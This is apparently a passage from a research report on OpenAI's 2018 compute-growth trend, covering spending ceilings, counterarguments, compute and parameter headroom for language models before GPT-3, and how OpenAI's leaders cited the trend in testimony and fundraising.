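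Because costs grow so fast, raising or lowering the spending ceiling changes the end of the trend by only months. A company with a lower ceiling, a tenth of its research budget, would reach it in 2.4 to 2.9 years. Spending the world's entire hardware budget, which OpenAI put at $1 trillion, on one run would extend the trend by less than a year beyond the government's limit.

The growth rate matters more, and section 2 found that the rate depended heavily on which systems went into the fit. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps Carey's other figures, with his formula corrected (arithmetic):

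| Assumption | Time until a $20 billion run |
| --- | --- |
| Carey's figures | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| Start at $1 million instead of $10 million | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| Start at $35 million, the price of the hardware | 2.9 to 3.5 years |
| Start from OpenAI's fitted line, 12 to 50 times below AlphaGo Zero | 4.6 to 6.4 years |
| Doubling time of 4.2 months | 4.2 to 5.4 years |
| Doubling time of 5.6 months | 5.9 to 8.4 years |

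A slower trend lasts longer because spending takes longer to reach its limit, but the final run is not much larger. At constant prices, a $20 billion run buys 2,000 times as much compute as a $10 million run, however many years it takes to get there. Waiting increases the final run's compute only because operations become cheaper in the meantime. With Carey's figures, the largest private run at the limit would use about 3,900 to 23,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute.

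### How cheaper chips stretch the limit to ten years

The upper end of Carey's range assumes a hypothetical improvement in hardware. If specialised chips made compute 1,000 times cheaper on top of the normal fall in prices, the same budget would cover three more tenfold increases in compute. By his figures, that would add 3.4 to 4.2 years to the government's 5 to 6 years, for a maximum of about 10.

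A single improvement of this kind postpones the limit by a fixed time, after which costs grow at the same rate as before. Hernandez, the co-author of OpenAI's analysis, took a similar view of AI chips. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said they could be thought of as mostly an offset, possibly a large one, on top of Moore's law, which he considered the more important trend over the long run. For decades, most specialised chips had been a poor investment because ordinary processors, improving with Moore's law, caught up with them within two to four years.

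Carey thought the economy would have to start growing tenfold or more each year for the trend to last much beyond a decade. He called this "a really extreme scenario" and could imagine it only if some very powerful AI technology produced enormous gains.

Carey's headline range of 3.5 to 10 years covers different scenarios, though it is easy to misread as uncertainty around one estimate. The 3.5-year figure applies if a company pays and hardware prices fall slowly, and the 10-year figure applies if the United States government pays, hardware prices fall quickly and someone invents chips that are 1,000 times cheaper. Carey did not estimate how likely any of these conditions were.

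### A limit is not a forecast

Carey wrote that his figures were "upper bounds" and that the trend could stop sooner, suddenly or gradually, for instance if AI research turned out to be less economically useful. His argument shows that a run costing more than $200 billion was implausible. It gives no reason to expect a run costing $1 billion, because being able to spend $20 billion does not mean that Google would want to.

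Whether a buyer will pay for a larger training run depends on the results of earlier ones. Lennart Heim, who worked with Sevilla on the 2022 compute study, discussed the same ceiling in an interview with Fortune (2024). He said that before anyone spends 1% of GDP on one training run, "the capabilities need to be quite good". The trend could therefore end at any step where the results so far don't seem to justify the next increase in cost.

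Greg Brockman of OpenAI had predicted that the trend would continue for five more years. Carey called this bold because, by his estimate, companies would have dropped out by then. Training costs grew much more slowly than either man's reasoning would imply, by roughly threefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) and 2.4-fold according to Cottier and colleagues.

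Carey also compared the trend with the computing needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, roughly a childhood. The median of the estimates he used implies 7 million petaflop/s-days, about 3,500 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, which the trend would reach in about three and a half years. It would take 14 months longer to reach the compute for a simulation of nearly 300 years, the time Carey equated with AlphaGo Zero's Go playing. Simulating the evolution of nervous systems was out of reach for decades. But the estimates for the 18-year simulation run from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to 70 trillion, which the trend could not reach before the money ran out. This range is too wide for the milestone to be of much use in predicting timing.

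### Garfinkel's opposite conclusion

Many people had taken OpenAI's data as a sign that very capable AI would come sooner than they had thought. Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the data more naturally suggested the opposite. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, he reasoned, they had overestimated what each increase in compute achieved. Drawing on Carey, he argued that they had also overestimated how long the growth could last.

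A simple example shows how strong the effect could be if compute is the only source of progress and every doubling brings the same improvement. An observer who assumed an 18-month Moore's law would have credited the advances of 2012 to 2017 to 12-fold growth in compute, or 3.6 doublings. OpenAI found 300,000-fold growth, or 18.2 doublings, so each doubling achieved only a fifth of what the observer had believed. If the money then runs out and the doubling time returns from 3.4 months to two years, progress slows to a seventh of its previous pace.

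Garfinkel used OpenAI's premise that compute was one of the main drivers of progress and expected a milder version of this, in which progress would slow fairly soon and people would then be "underwhelmed by how far along we are". His conclusion depends on that premise, because a halt in compute growth would matter less if algorithms or data had driven most of the progress. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the analysis had not made clear whether compute was more important than the other factors.

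Garfinkel supported his reading by pointing out that observers usually worry when spending grows quickly in other sciences. The pharmaceutical industry uses the term "Eroom's Law" (Moore spelled backwards) to describe how new drugs have appeared at a steady rate even though research spending has grown exponentially and the tools of drug discovery have become much more powerful. He also cited *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom and colleagues (2018), which is similarly pessimistic about agriculture and chip manufacturing. He argued that anyone who wanted to treat AI differently should give clear and compelling reasons, though he allowed that such reasons might exist.

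The comparison with drug development shows that an input trend is not good news by itself, but it is less persuasive as a prediction about AI. Drug companies can count the drugs they bring to market, whereas in 2018 AI had no agreed measure of output that would show whether progress had been steady, fast or slow. Drug spending also rose in an industry that was already large, while AI started from almost nothing. Hernandez described AlexNet's hardware as more or less a researcher's "souped-up gaming rig", and said that people kept adding compute as long as the returns exceeded the cost. When the first purchase is that cheap, spending can grow enormously before poor returns become a problem.

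### Could compute cross a threshold first?

In a footnote, Garfinkel suggested one way to defend the optimistic reading. If matching the human brain takes some minimum amount of compute, and having that amount is nearly enough to train systems that can do much of what people do, then low returns so far would not matter much. Faster growth in compute would bring the threshold closer, perhaps to five years away instead of ten.

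He thought this case was very hard to make convincingly. It needs an estimate of the threshold that does not rely on current returns, a reason to think growth will reach the threshold before the money runs out, and a reason to think little else will be missing at that point. Without those, he wrote, the data should not substantially raise anyone's probability of "near-term AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual work.

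A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2019 defended the threshold argument. Its author treated a system's capability as its compute multiplied by the effectiveness of its algorithms. An observer who learns that compute is higher than they thought must then lower their estimate of the algorithms or raise their estimate of capability, and how far the capability estimate can move depends on how well capability can be measured. The author accepted that lowering the estimate of the algorithms was probably the right default. But a lower estimate did not have to mean a later date for human-level AI if compute was about to reach the level of the brain.

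To support this, the author preferred lower estimates of the brain's computing power than the median Carey had used. One of them, 10^16 operations per second, implies about 66,000 petaflop/s-days over 18 years, only 35 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. At Carey's starting cost, that run would cost $350 million even if hardware got no cheaper. His median estimate requires 3,500 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, which barely fits under a $20 billion ceiling if hardware prices fall slowly. A $2 billion ceiling would be too low, because it buys at most 1,100 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. Whether compute would cross the threshold in time therefore depended mainly on the estimate of the brain's computing power, about which OpenAI's data provided no evidence.

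A commenter on the post trusted forecasts that extrapolate observed progress more than forecasts based solely on compute, but still thought the predicted dates should be later if the forecasters had not known how fast compute was growing. For someone who forecasts when compute will reach a threshold, faster growth would instead make the date slightly earlier, as Garfinkel acknowledged in a footnote. Two readers could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same chart because they started with different models of where progress comes from.

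### What this meant for the size of models

Neither Carey nor Garfinkel asked about the size of models. Carey's analysis comes closest, because a limit on spending also limits compute. It implied that money alone would not prevent much larger runs for at least a few years. This answered one possible objection to expecting larger language models but gave no positive reason to expect them. Carey's limit also applied to the record run in any field. Even if the record had stopped at AlphaGo Zero, language models could have grown a great deal before reaching it.

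More compute also does not necessarily mean proportionally more parameters. AlphaGo Zero used much of its compute to play games. For the same projected cost, a laboratory with 3,900 times as much compute for a language model could make the model 3,900 times as large and train it on the same amount of text, or increase both the model and the text about 62-fold (√3,900).

Garfinkel's argument affects predictions of model size only through the returns that laboratories expect on their spending. If each doubling of compute brings little improvement, laboratories have less reason to pay for the next one. But low returns can also lead to larger models, because a given improvement then requires more doublings. Spending on drug research, for example, kept growing exponentially while returns fell. A reader in 2018 could therefore have accepted all of Garfinkel's claims about capability and still expected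 much larger models, provided that the results remained worth paying for.

Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 measurements fit this possibility. With the exponent they found, doubling the compute reduces a language model's loss by only about 3.4% (2^−0.05 = 0.966). That improvement is small, as Garfinkel had suspected, but it was steady across the range they tested, so a laboratory could decide whether a series of such reductions was worth the cost.

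Garfinkel also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects. If progress depends on how much compute a typical talented researcher has, the trend implies relatively little about capability. This objection is much weaker for predictions of model size, because a larger language model needs only one laboratory willing to pay for it.

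## What the trend implied for language models before GPT-3

In June 2018, a month after publishing its compute chart, OpenAI released GPT, which it had trained with about 1/1,900 of AlphaGo Zero's compute. Anyone who compared the two systems could see room for much larger language models without projecting the trend, because a laboratory only had to use as much compute on text as DeepMind had already used on Go.

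### The compute behind language systems

OpenAI's announcement of GPT includes this calculation:

8 GPUs × 30 days × 0.012 petaflop/s each × 0.33 ≈ 0.95 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI estimated that training GPT took 0.96 petaflop/s-days, using the same GPU-time method as in *AI and compute*. That is about 11 times as much compute as the original transformer used (0.089 petaflop/s-days), but only about 1/80 as much as Google's Neural Machine Translation system used in 2016, if OpenAI's guess of 79 petaflop/s-days for that system is right.

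OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 but did not publish a figure for its training compute until May 2020, when Brown and colleagues wrote that a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model took "tens of petaflop/s-days". Outsiders could have estimated the figure as early as June 2019, when *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) reported that GPT-2 had trained for one week on 32 of Google's TPUv3 chips. Strubell and colleagues got this detail from GPT-2's developers via Reddit.

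The estimate also needs the speed of the hardware. A forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, uses 420 trillion operations per second for a TPUv3 board, which carries four chips, and assumes 33% utilisation. If GPT-2 used 32 chips, that makes 8 boards:

8 boards × 0.42 petaflop/s × 7 days × 0.33 ≈ 7.8 petaflop/s-days.

If "32 TPUv3" meant 32 boards, the estimate is four times as large, at 31 petaflop/s-days. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM*, a page on training very large language models, says that BERT and GPT-2 needed "hundreds of exaflops", which is between 1 and 12 petaflop/s-days and favours the lower estimate. The GPT-3 paper's "tens" of petaflop/s-days for GPT-2 favours the higher one, but the paper's appendix on compute has no entry for GPT-2. The nearest entry is a GPT-3 variant with 1.3 billion parameters, at 27.5 petaflop/s-days, so "tens" may describe that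 model instead.

Brown and colleagues calculated the compute for three other models from the number of parameters and training tokens. The models' developers had already published enough detail for an observer in early 2020 to do the same. By Brown and colleagues' count, BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model for interpreting text, had 355 million parameters and processed 250 billion tokens. RoBERTa-Large, Facebook's 2019 version, had the same number of parameters and processed 2,000 billion tokens. T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, had up to 11 billion parameters and processed 1,000 billion tokens. T5 uses only half its parameters on any given token, so training takes 3 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

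NVIDIA's 2019 language model had 8.3 billion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP (139 petaflop/s-days) to train. The last column of the table shows AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days divided by each system's compute.

| System | Date | Petaflop/s-days | AlphaGo Zero's compute as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Neural Machine Translation | September 2016 | 79 | 24 |
| Original transformer (translation) | June 2017 | 0.089 | 21,000 |
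| GPT | June 2018 | 0.96 | 1,900 |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 6.2 | 300 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 8 to 31 | 60 to 240 |
| RoBERTa-Large | July 2019 | 49 | 38 |
| NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model | September 2019 | 139 | 13 |
| T5-11B | October 2019 | 382 | 5 |

### A thousandfold increase without a new record

In June 2018, language models could therefore have grown about 1,900-fold in training compute before matching AlphaGo Zero's record, even if the 3.4-month doubling trend had stopped then.

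This argument is stronger than extrapolation because it relies on what had already happened and does not need the record to keep rising. The headroom also does not depend on the doubling time, which varied greatly with the choice of systems. A forecaster who projected the record two years ahead would have expected it to grow 133-fold with a doubling time of 3.4 months, but only 20-fold with the 5.6 months that fits the systems up to 2015.

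Errors in the individual estimates affect the size of the headroom, but not enough to change the conclusion. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. Even if AlphaGo Zero had used a third of its estimated compute and GPT had used three times its estimate, AlphaGo Zero would still have used about 215 times as much compute as GPT.

Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the compute growth that OpenAI's trendline implied for language models was possible in 2018 without any further growth in the record for training compute. A language model that matched the 2018 record would have used 1,900 times GPT's compute. Lohn and Musser put the trendline at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release, about 21,000 times GPT's compute.

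Companies could also afford this much compute. Strubell and colleagues used cloud prices of up to $8 an hour for a TPUv3. At that price, matching AlphaGo Zero's compute would have cost about $2.6 million if the $8 covered a whole board, or $10 million if it covered one chip (this report's calculation, again assuming 33% utilisation). Both figures are far below Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a private training run.

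AlphaGo Zero may be the wrong comparison. In a later analysis of compute trends, Epoch AI excluded it and its predecessor AlphaGo Master from one fit because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. Without the board-game programs, the largest system with a known figure on OpenAI's chart is Google's translation system. Using that system as the record would cut the headroom in June 2018 to a factor of about 80, with a range of 26 to 260 because the translation figure is rough. GPT-2 used less compute than this lower record, but T5 used more. Even so, AlphaGo Zero had shown that a company would pay for a training run as large as its own.

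From GPT to T5, the training compute of language models grew 400-fold in 16 months, doubling about every 1.9 months. The 3.4-month trend would have given a factor of 26. By October 2019, the largest language model was within a factor of 5 of the record, set by AlphaGo Zero. In June 2018, the argument from the trend would have correctly predicted the growth that followed, but by early 2020 it supported only one more modest increase. Expecting anything larger meant believing that somebody would pay for a new record. GPT-3 went on to use about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

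Epoch AI later found the same pattern in a larger set of models. Compute for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, roughly twice as fast as for notable models in general. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year once they had caught up with the rest of the field. Epoch AI dated the slowdown to mid-2020, with a 90% interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Part of the earlier growth was therefore a one-off catch-up. An observer could have expected it from the gap in compute between language models and the rest of the field, but should not have projected it past the point where that gap closed.

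### Why spend it on language?

Every AI system trained with less compute than AlphaGo Zero had this headroom, including speech recognisers and image networks, so the calculation gave no reason to favour language models. In June 2018, the reasons to favour them were GPT's early results and the kind of data it used.

OpenAI had trained GPT on a few thousand books, about 5 gigabytes of text, and then adapted it to a range of language tasks. GPT beat the best earlier results on three tests of common sense and reading comprehension by a wide margin. On one, which involves choosing the right ending to a short story, the score rose from 77.6 to 86.5. OpenAI also observed that a model that predicted text better usually did better on the other tasks. Because OpenAI had used a single machine with eight GPUs, it saw "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data.

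Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave a related reason in an interview with VentureBeat that month. Many AI systems depended on rare and expensive labelled data, such as photographs tagged by hand. A language model learns from raw text, so a developer can give it whole libraries without paying anyone to label them. Brockman mentioned the 3.5-month doubling in the same answer, but as a separate point about compute. The supply of text matters for the inference from the compute trend to larger language models because extra compute is of little use to a system that runs out of data.

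Google used perhaps 79 petaflop/s-days to train a translation system. This was some further evidence that a company would pay for large language systems when it had a product to use them in, though GPT had no such product in 2018.

There were also reasons to doubt that the money would go to language models. OpenAI listed GPT's month of training on eight GPUs as a drawback and called it expensive. When GPT answered questions without being adapted to the task, a simple word-matching method beat it. A year later, Strubell and colleagues noted that the models that used the most compute got the highest scores, but they urged the field to prioritize efficient algorithms and hardware. They worried that costs were shutting out universities. Other researchers tried to get the same performance from smaller models.

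In 2018, the evidence for choosing language models to scale up was promising but thin, and it came from what the models could do, not from the compute trend.

### Whether one language model could use thousands of chips

A laboratory that could afford as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had used also needed a way to use it within a reasonable time. One chip would have taken decades, so many chips had to work on the same language model at once. Dividing the work had been easy for AlphaGo Zero because different chips could play separate games, but training a language model involved no such games.

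With data parallelism, the chips split a batch of examples and average their results into a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Each batch produces one update, and the updates have to happen one after another because each starts from the parameters the last one produced. More chips can therefore shorten training only if larger batches make each update more useful.

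McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, studied how large a batch can usefully be. With a small batch, the gradient is mostly noise, and averaging over more examples improves it a great deal. Once the batch is large enough to give nearly the right direction, further examples are mostly wasted. The authors measured where this change occurs with the gradient noise scale. In its simple form, this is the variance of the gradient between examples, summed over all the parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Their theory predicts that

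progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size).

A batch equal to the noise scale gives half of the maximum progress per update. If a laboratory starts with a batch one tenth of that size, using ten times as many chips to reach the noise scale makes each update 5.5 times as effective. Another tenfold increase multiplies that effectiveness by only 1.8.

To test this, they trained networks on image recognition, text prediction, image generation and video games. For most tasks, they trained with many different batch sizes, found the best learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) for each, and recorded how many updates and examples the network needed to reach a given score. The results fitted a simple trade-off:

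(updates ÷ fewest possible updates − 1) × (examples ÷ fewest possible examples − 1) = 1.

The balance point is the critical batch size, at which training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. The noise scale, which a developer can measure in a single run, predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. That is rough, but the critical batch sizes themselves varied by much more:

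| Task | Critical batch size, averaged over training |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 200 images |
| Recognising photographs (ImageNet) | 15,000 images |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | 100,000 tokens |
| Atari games | 400 to 8,000 frames |
| Dota, one against one | 3 million frames |
| Dota, five against five | more than 8 million frames |

The last value is an estimate, because a full set of experiments would have been too expensive. The units also differ, and a token contains far less information than a photograph.

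A made-up example shows what the text result means for a large model. Suppose training has to cover 300 billion tokens and each update takes two seconds. Batches of 100,000 tokens require 3 million updates, which take 69 days. Batches of 2 million tokens, with 20 times as many chips, require 150,000 updates, which take three and a half days. If 100,000 tokens had been a fixed limit on batch size for language models, a laboratory could have used only a moderate number of chips efficiently, whatever its budget.

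The study gave reasons to expect the limit to rise. The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during a training run, and for text it started at 700 tokens. Models of different sizes had about the same noise scale when they predicted text equally well, but larger models eventually predicted it better, and their noise scale then rose further. A laboratory that built larger language models could therefore expect to use more chips to train each one.

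*How AI training scales* (2018), OpenAI's summary of the study for a general audience, described this finding as "removing one potential limit to further growth of AI systems" and linked it directly to the 3.5-month doubling in training compute. OpenAI considered the limits of parallel training harder to predict than willingness to spend, and it now had evidence that more difficult tasks and better models would allow more parallel training than before.

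For language, this evidence was limited. McCandlish and colleagues had tested three sizes of a single-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, on sequences of only 20 tokens, and had not tested a transformer. *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks*, a parallel study from Google Research, did test one and found that it could use much larger batches than an LSTM on the same Billion Word text. But a dataset a thousand times as large did not allow larger batches. Brown and colleagues later used batches of 0.5 million tokens for their smallest model and 2 million for one with 13 billion parameters, which supported the optimistic reading.

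Memory was another constraint, which a count of operations does not measure. According to NVIDIA, a model with well over a billion parameters did not fit in one GPU's memory along with everything else that training required. Developers had to split it across several chips, and existing methods for this either needed special software or slowed down as the number of chips grew. In 2019, NVIDIA showed that the problem was solvable for a model with 8.3 billion parameters. The model ran on 512 GPUs at 76% of the speed they would have reached if splitting the work had caused no slowdown.

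By the end of 2019, an observer had fairly good grounds to think that a laboratory could train a language model with as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had used, which had been only a plausible guess in June 2018. The noise-scale study strengthened the case for continued growth in compute by removing an objection, but it did not address whether larger models would be worth their cost.

### How many parameters the compute would buy

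An observer could not have predicted the size of the models from an exact forecast of compute alone, because a developer can also use compute to train on more text.

AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days are 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the number of parameters times the number of tokens comes to 2.7 × 10^22 (arithmetic):

| Tokens processed | Parameters |
| --- | --- |
| 40 billion | 670 billion |
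| 140 billion, about as many as GPT | 190 billion |
| 300 billion, as many as GPT-3 | 89 billion |
| 20 for each parameter, or 730 billion in total | 37 billion |

The first row corresponds to somewhat less than two passes through the 22.9 billion tokens of web text that Kaplan and colleagues used. The second is calculated from GPT's compute and its 100 million parameters. The last uses a rule of thumb from 2022, which was not available in early 2020.

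The largest model in the table is 18 times the size of the smallest. At a 3.4-month doubling time, compute takes 14 months to grow that much. Even an observer who knew the exact amount of compute in the next big training run would have been uncertain about the model's size by a factor equal to more than a year of growth in compute.

BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large had the same number of parameters, but RoBERTa-Large used eight times as much compute because it processed eight times as many tokens. If Facebook's approach to RoBERTa had become the norm, training compute could have kept growing rapidly while models stayed the same size.

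Advice on how to divide the compute also changed. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase to make the model larger. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare compare their rule with a later one. The best number of parameters grows with compute to the power 0.73 under the 2020 rule and 0.49 under the later rule, so ten times as much compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large under the 2020 rule and 3.1 times as large under the later one. An observer in early 2020 who expected laboratories to follow the advice of the time would have predicted larger models than the compute trend alone could justify. That prediction would have been reasonable, but it would have rested on experiments with language models rather than on the compute trend.

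### Parameter counts as a second trend

An observer interested in the size of language models could also have looked at size directly. In the introduction to the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues list the growth of transformer language models up to early 2020:

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | OpenAI | June 2018 | 100 million |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 300 million |
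| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | September 2019 | 8 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |

This series is also an input trend. It grows 170-fold in 20 months. A least-squares line through the six points gives a doubling time of 2.6 months, which is shorter than that of OpenAI's compute trend.

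The series has a clear advantage over the compute chart for predicting larger language models because it is about language models, so nobody has to assume that the resources will go to language. Four companies had built the six models, so the growth was less likely to depend on one laboratory's enthusiasm.

But the growth rate depends heavily on where the series starts. Brown and colleagues start with GPT in their introduction, but they mention earlier, larger models in their review of related work. The original transformer of June 2017 had a version with 213 million parameters, and growth from there to 17 billion gives a doubling time of 5.1 months. The doubling time is about a year if the series starts with a 2016 LSTM language model that had more than a billion parameters.

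The series leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token and so need much less compute than their size suggests. In 2017, researchers built language models of this kind with 100 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as Turing-NLG. Excluding them is sensible if the aim is to track parameters and compute together, and Brown and colleagues accordingly claimed a record only among models that were not "sparse" in this way. If they are included, however, the parameter count of the largest language model did not grow between 2017 and early 2020.

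Growth also slowed towards the end of the series. The number of parameters doubled about every two months from GPT to GPT-2, but about every four and a half months from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG. With so few data points, the slowdown could easily be chance.

The projected date for a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, depends heavily on the starting point. From Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters, a doubling time of 2.6 months gives a date around November 2020, 5.1 months gives July 2021, and one year gives the middle of 2023. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, earlier than any of these dates.

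## Who relied on the trend between 2018 and early 2020

Between 2018 and early 2020, many people cited the 3.4-month doubling of training compute in testimony, articles and research papers, but there is much less evidence that it changed what anyone spent. OpenAI is the best-documented case, because people there published the figure and also helped decide how large the next training runs would be.

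### Brockman's testimony to Congress

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified before two subcommittees of the House science committee on 26 June 2018. He argued that AGI might arrive sooner than most people expected, and the growth of compute was his main evidence. His written and spoken versions of the forecast differ a great deal.

Brockman told the members in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, that current technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years. This was a modest claim about what was possible. Even if compute only doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, which most people would call substantial. But a few lines earlier, just after giving the 3.5-month doubling time, he had written "We expect this trend to continue", with no end date.

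According to the printed record of the hearing, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he said that OpenAI expected the doubling to continue for five years on proven hardware, without breakthroughs such as quantum computing. He compared the growth to a phone battery whose life grows from a day to 800 years and then, five years later, to 100 million years.

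The battery figures show that he meant the doubling time literally. An increase from 800 years to 100 million years is a factor of 125,000, or 16.9 doublings, which over 60 months means one doubling every 3.5 months. Later in the hearing he spoke of "about ten orders of magnitude" over the decade, which also fits (300,000 × 125,000 ≈ 4 × 10^10).

The spoken forecast therefore implied about 3,900 times as much growth as the weakest reading of the written one (125,000 ÷ 32). A run with 125,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute would cost between $70 billion and $480 billion, calculated from Carey's starting cost of $10 million and his price trends. That is far above his $20 billion ceiling for a private company.

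Brockman did not mention this cost in either version. The 2018 analysis had named researchers' willingness to pay as one of the two main causes of the growth. Brockman told Congress that the growth came partly from faster computers and partly from better ways of using many at once, and added that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware start-ups. A member of Congress could easily have concluded that the trend was a faster Moore's law, which would continue whether or not anyone spent more.

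He hardly mentioned language models. He brought up GPT, which OpenAI had released that month, in answer to a different worry, that AI systems would run out of labelled data. His main example was OpenAI Five, a system for playing the team video game Dota 2, which OpenAI had announced the day before. It had needed a cluster of around 10,000 machines. His testimony gave more reason to expect OpenAI to use its compute on games than on language models.

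In a conference abstract published by O'Reilly (2018), Brockman did connect language to the trend. The abstract lists "unprecedented language understanding" alongside robotics and Dota 2 among results that came from simple ideas and large amounts of computation. That description fits Dota 2 much better than GPT, which OpenAI had trained on a single machine with eight GPUs.

The members readily accepted the figure. Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s, thought the algorithms had changed little since then but found the difference in computing power "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap even without new ideas. Elizabeth Esty said the advances made Moore's law "look puny". Tim Persons, the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, was more doubtful about AGI, citing the complexity of the problem and the lack of an agreed definition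 of intelligence, but he did not dispute the growth in compute.

Nobody at the hearing asked how OpenAI had made its estimate or who would pay for the next five years. Members did not ask about the trend in their later written questions to Brockman, which the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology printed with his answers. Brockman chiefly recommended that governments start measuring progress in AI, and he offered OpenAI's compute study as an example of the measurement needed. The hearing is good evidence that the trend impressed legislators, but it does not show that they did anything in response.

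### What OpenAI's leaders expected in 2017

OpenAI's leaders were making similar forecasts privately before they published the estimate. OpenAI (2024) released internal emails during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, who had co-founded and funded the organisation. On 12 July 2017, ten months before *AI and compute*, Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, wrote to Musk and Brockman that there was "good reason to believe" deep-learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for four to five years. He contrasted this with the "comparatively leisurely pace of Moore's Law", for which he said the world was better prepared. Brockman used nearly the same growth rate, the same period and the same comparison in his testimony a year later.

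Sutskever based this on new chips designed for parallel work and two recent results, not on a line fitted to past systems. Google had used about a hundred times the usual amount of compute to design an image classifier automatically, and Facebook had trained an image network on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. In an update a month earlier, he had explained that a big cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments, but not finish a single large experiment sooner. Now it could run one experiment 100 times as large in about the same time, so a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as many machines to compete. He attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

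On this basis, Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million for the hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year. After that, he wrote, OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. His request was more than twice what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2017, which AI Business (2019), citing a Reuters report on tax filings, put at $7.9 million, about a quarter of OpenAI's expenses.

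OpenAI was planning for exponential growth in compute before it had published a doubling time, but it did not plan to use that compute on language models. Sutskever's June 2017 update covers Dota, robotics, learning new games and self-play, in which programs improve by competing against one another. Its only mention of language concerns simulated agents that develop their own language. In July he expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation". He did predict convincing chatbots within three years, along with "completely solved" robotics.

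The emails were written at the time, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish while it was defending itself in court. The accompanying timeline is OpenAI's recollection from 2024. In it, OpenAI says it realised it would need billions of dollars through its work on Dota in early 2017, which required far more compute than expected.

Competition had also been a reason to raise money from the start. In a November 2015 message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wanted OpenAI to announce much more than $100 million in funding so that it would not sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. That message did not depend on a growth rate, and neither did one from September 2016, in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, forwarded proposed terms for Microsoft to supply $60 million worth of compute for $10 million.

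At the 2026 trial, witnesses with a great deal at stake recalled events from almost nine years earlier. Brockman testified that Musk had wanted a new corporate structure in 2017 because a non-profit would struggle to raise the money OpenAI required, according to The Star's *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026). Much of Musk's testimony was about ways to find enough money to compete with Google and other for-profit companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The two sides disagreed about much else, but both described a shortage of money that would have existed even if compute had been doubling every 6 months.

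Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review (February 2020) links the trend to a decision more directly. Hao reports that Brockman and a few other core members began drafting a plan for reaching AGI in March 2017, saw that the compute behind leading results was doubling every 3.4 months, and concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money to keep up. This is the strongest evidence that the trend itself mattered, although Hao was reporting on events three years earlier and the 3.4-month figure must come from a later date. In March 2017 DeepMind had not yet published AlphaGo Zero, and OpenAI did not use 3.4 months in the first version of its analysis in 2018. Still, the growth was already visible. The systems in section 2 other than AlphaGo Zero all date from before 2017 and give a doubling time of 3.7 months.

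### The money raised in 2019

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a new company that could take money from investors but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round. In the announcement, which Brockman and Sutskever signed, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had "experienced firsthand" that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computational power, and that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". It expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff in the coming years.

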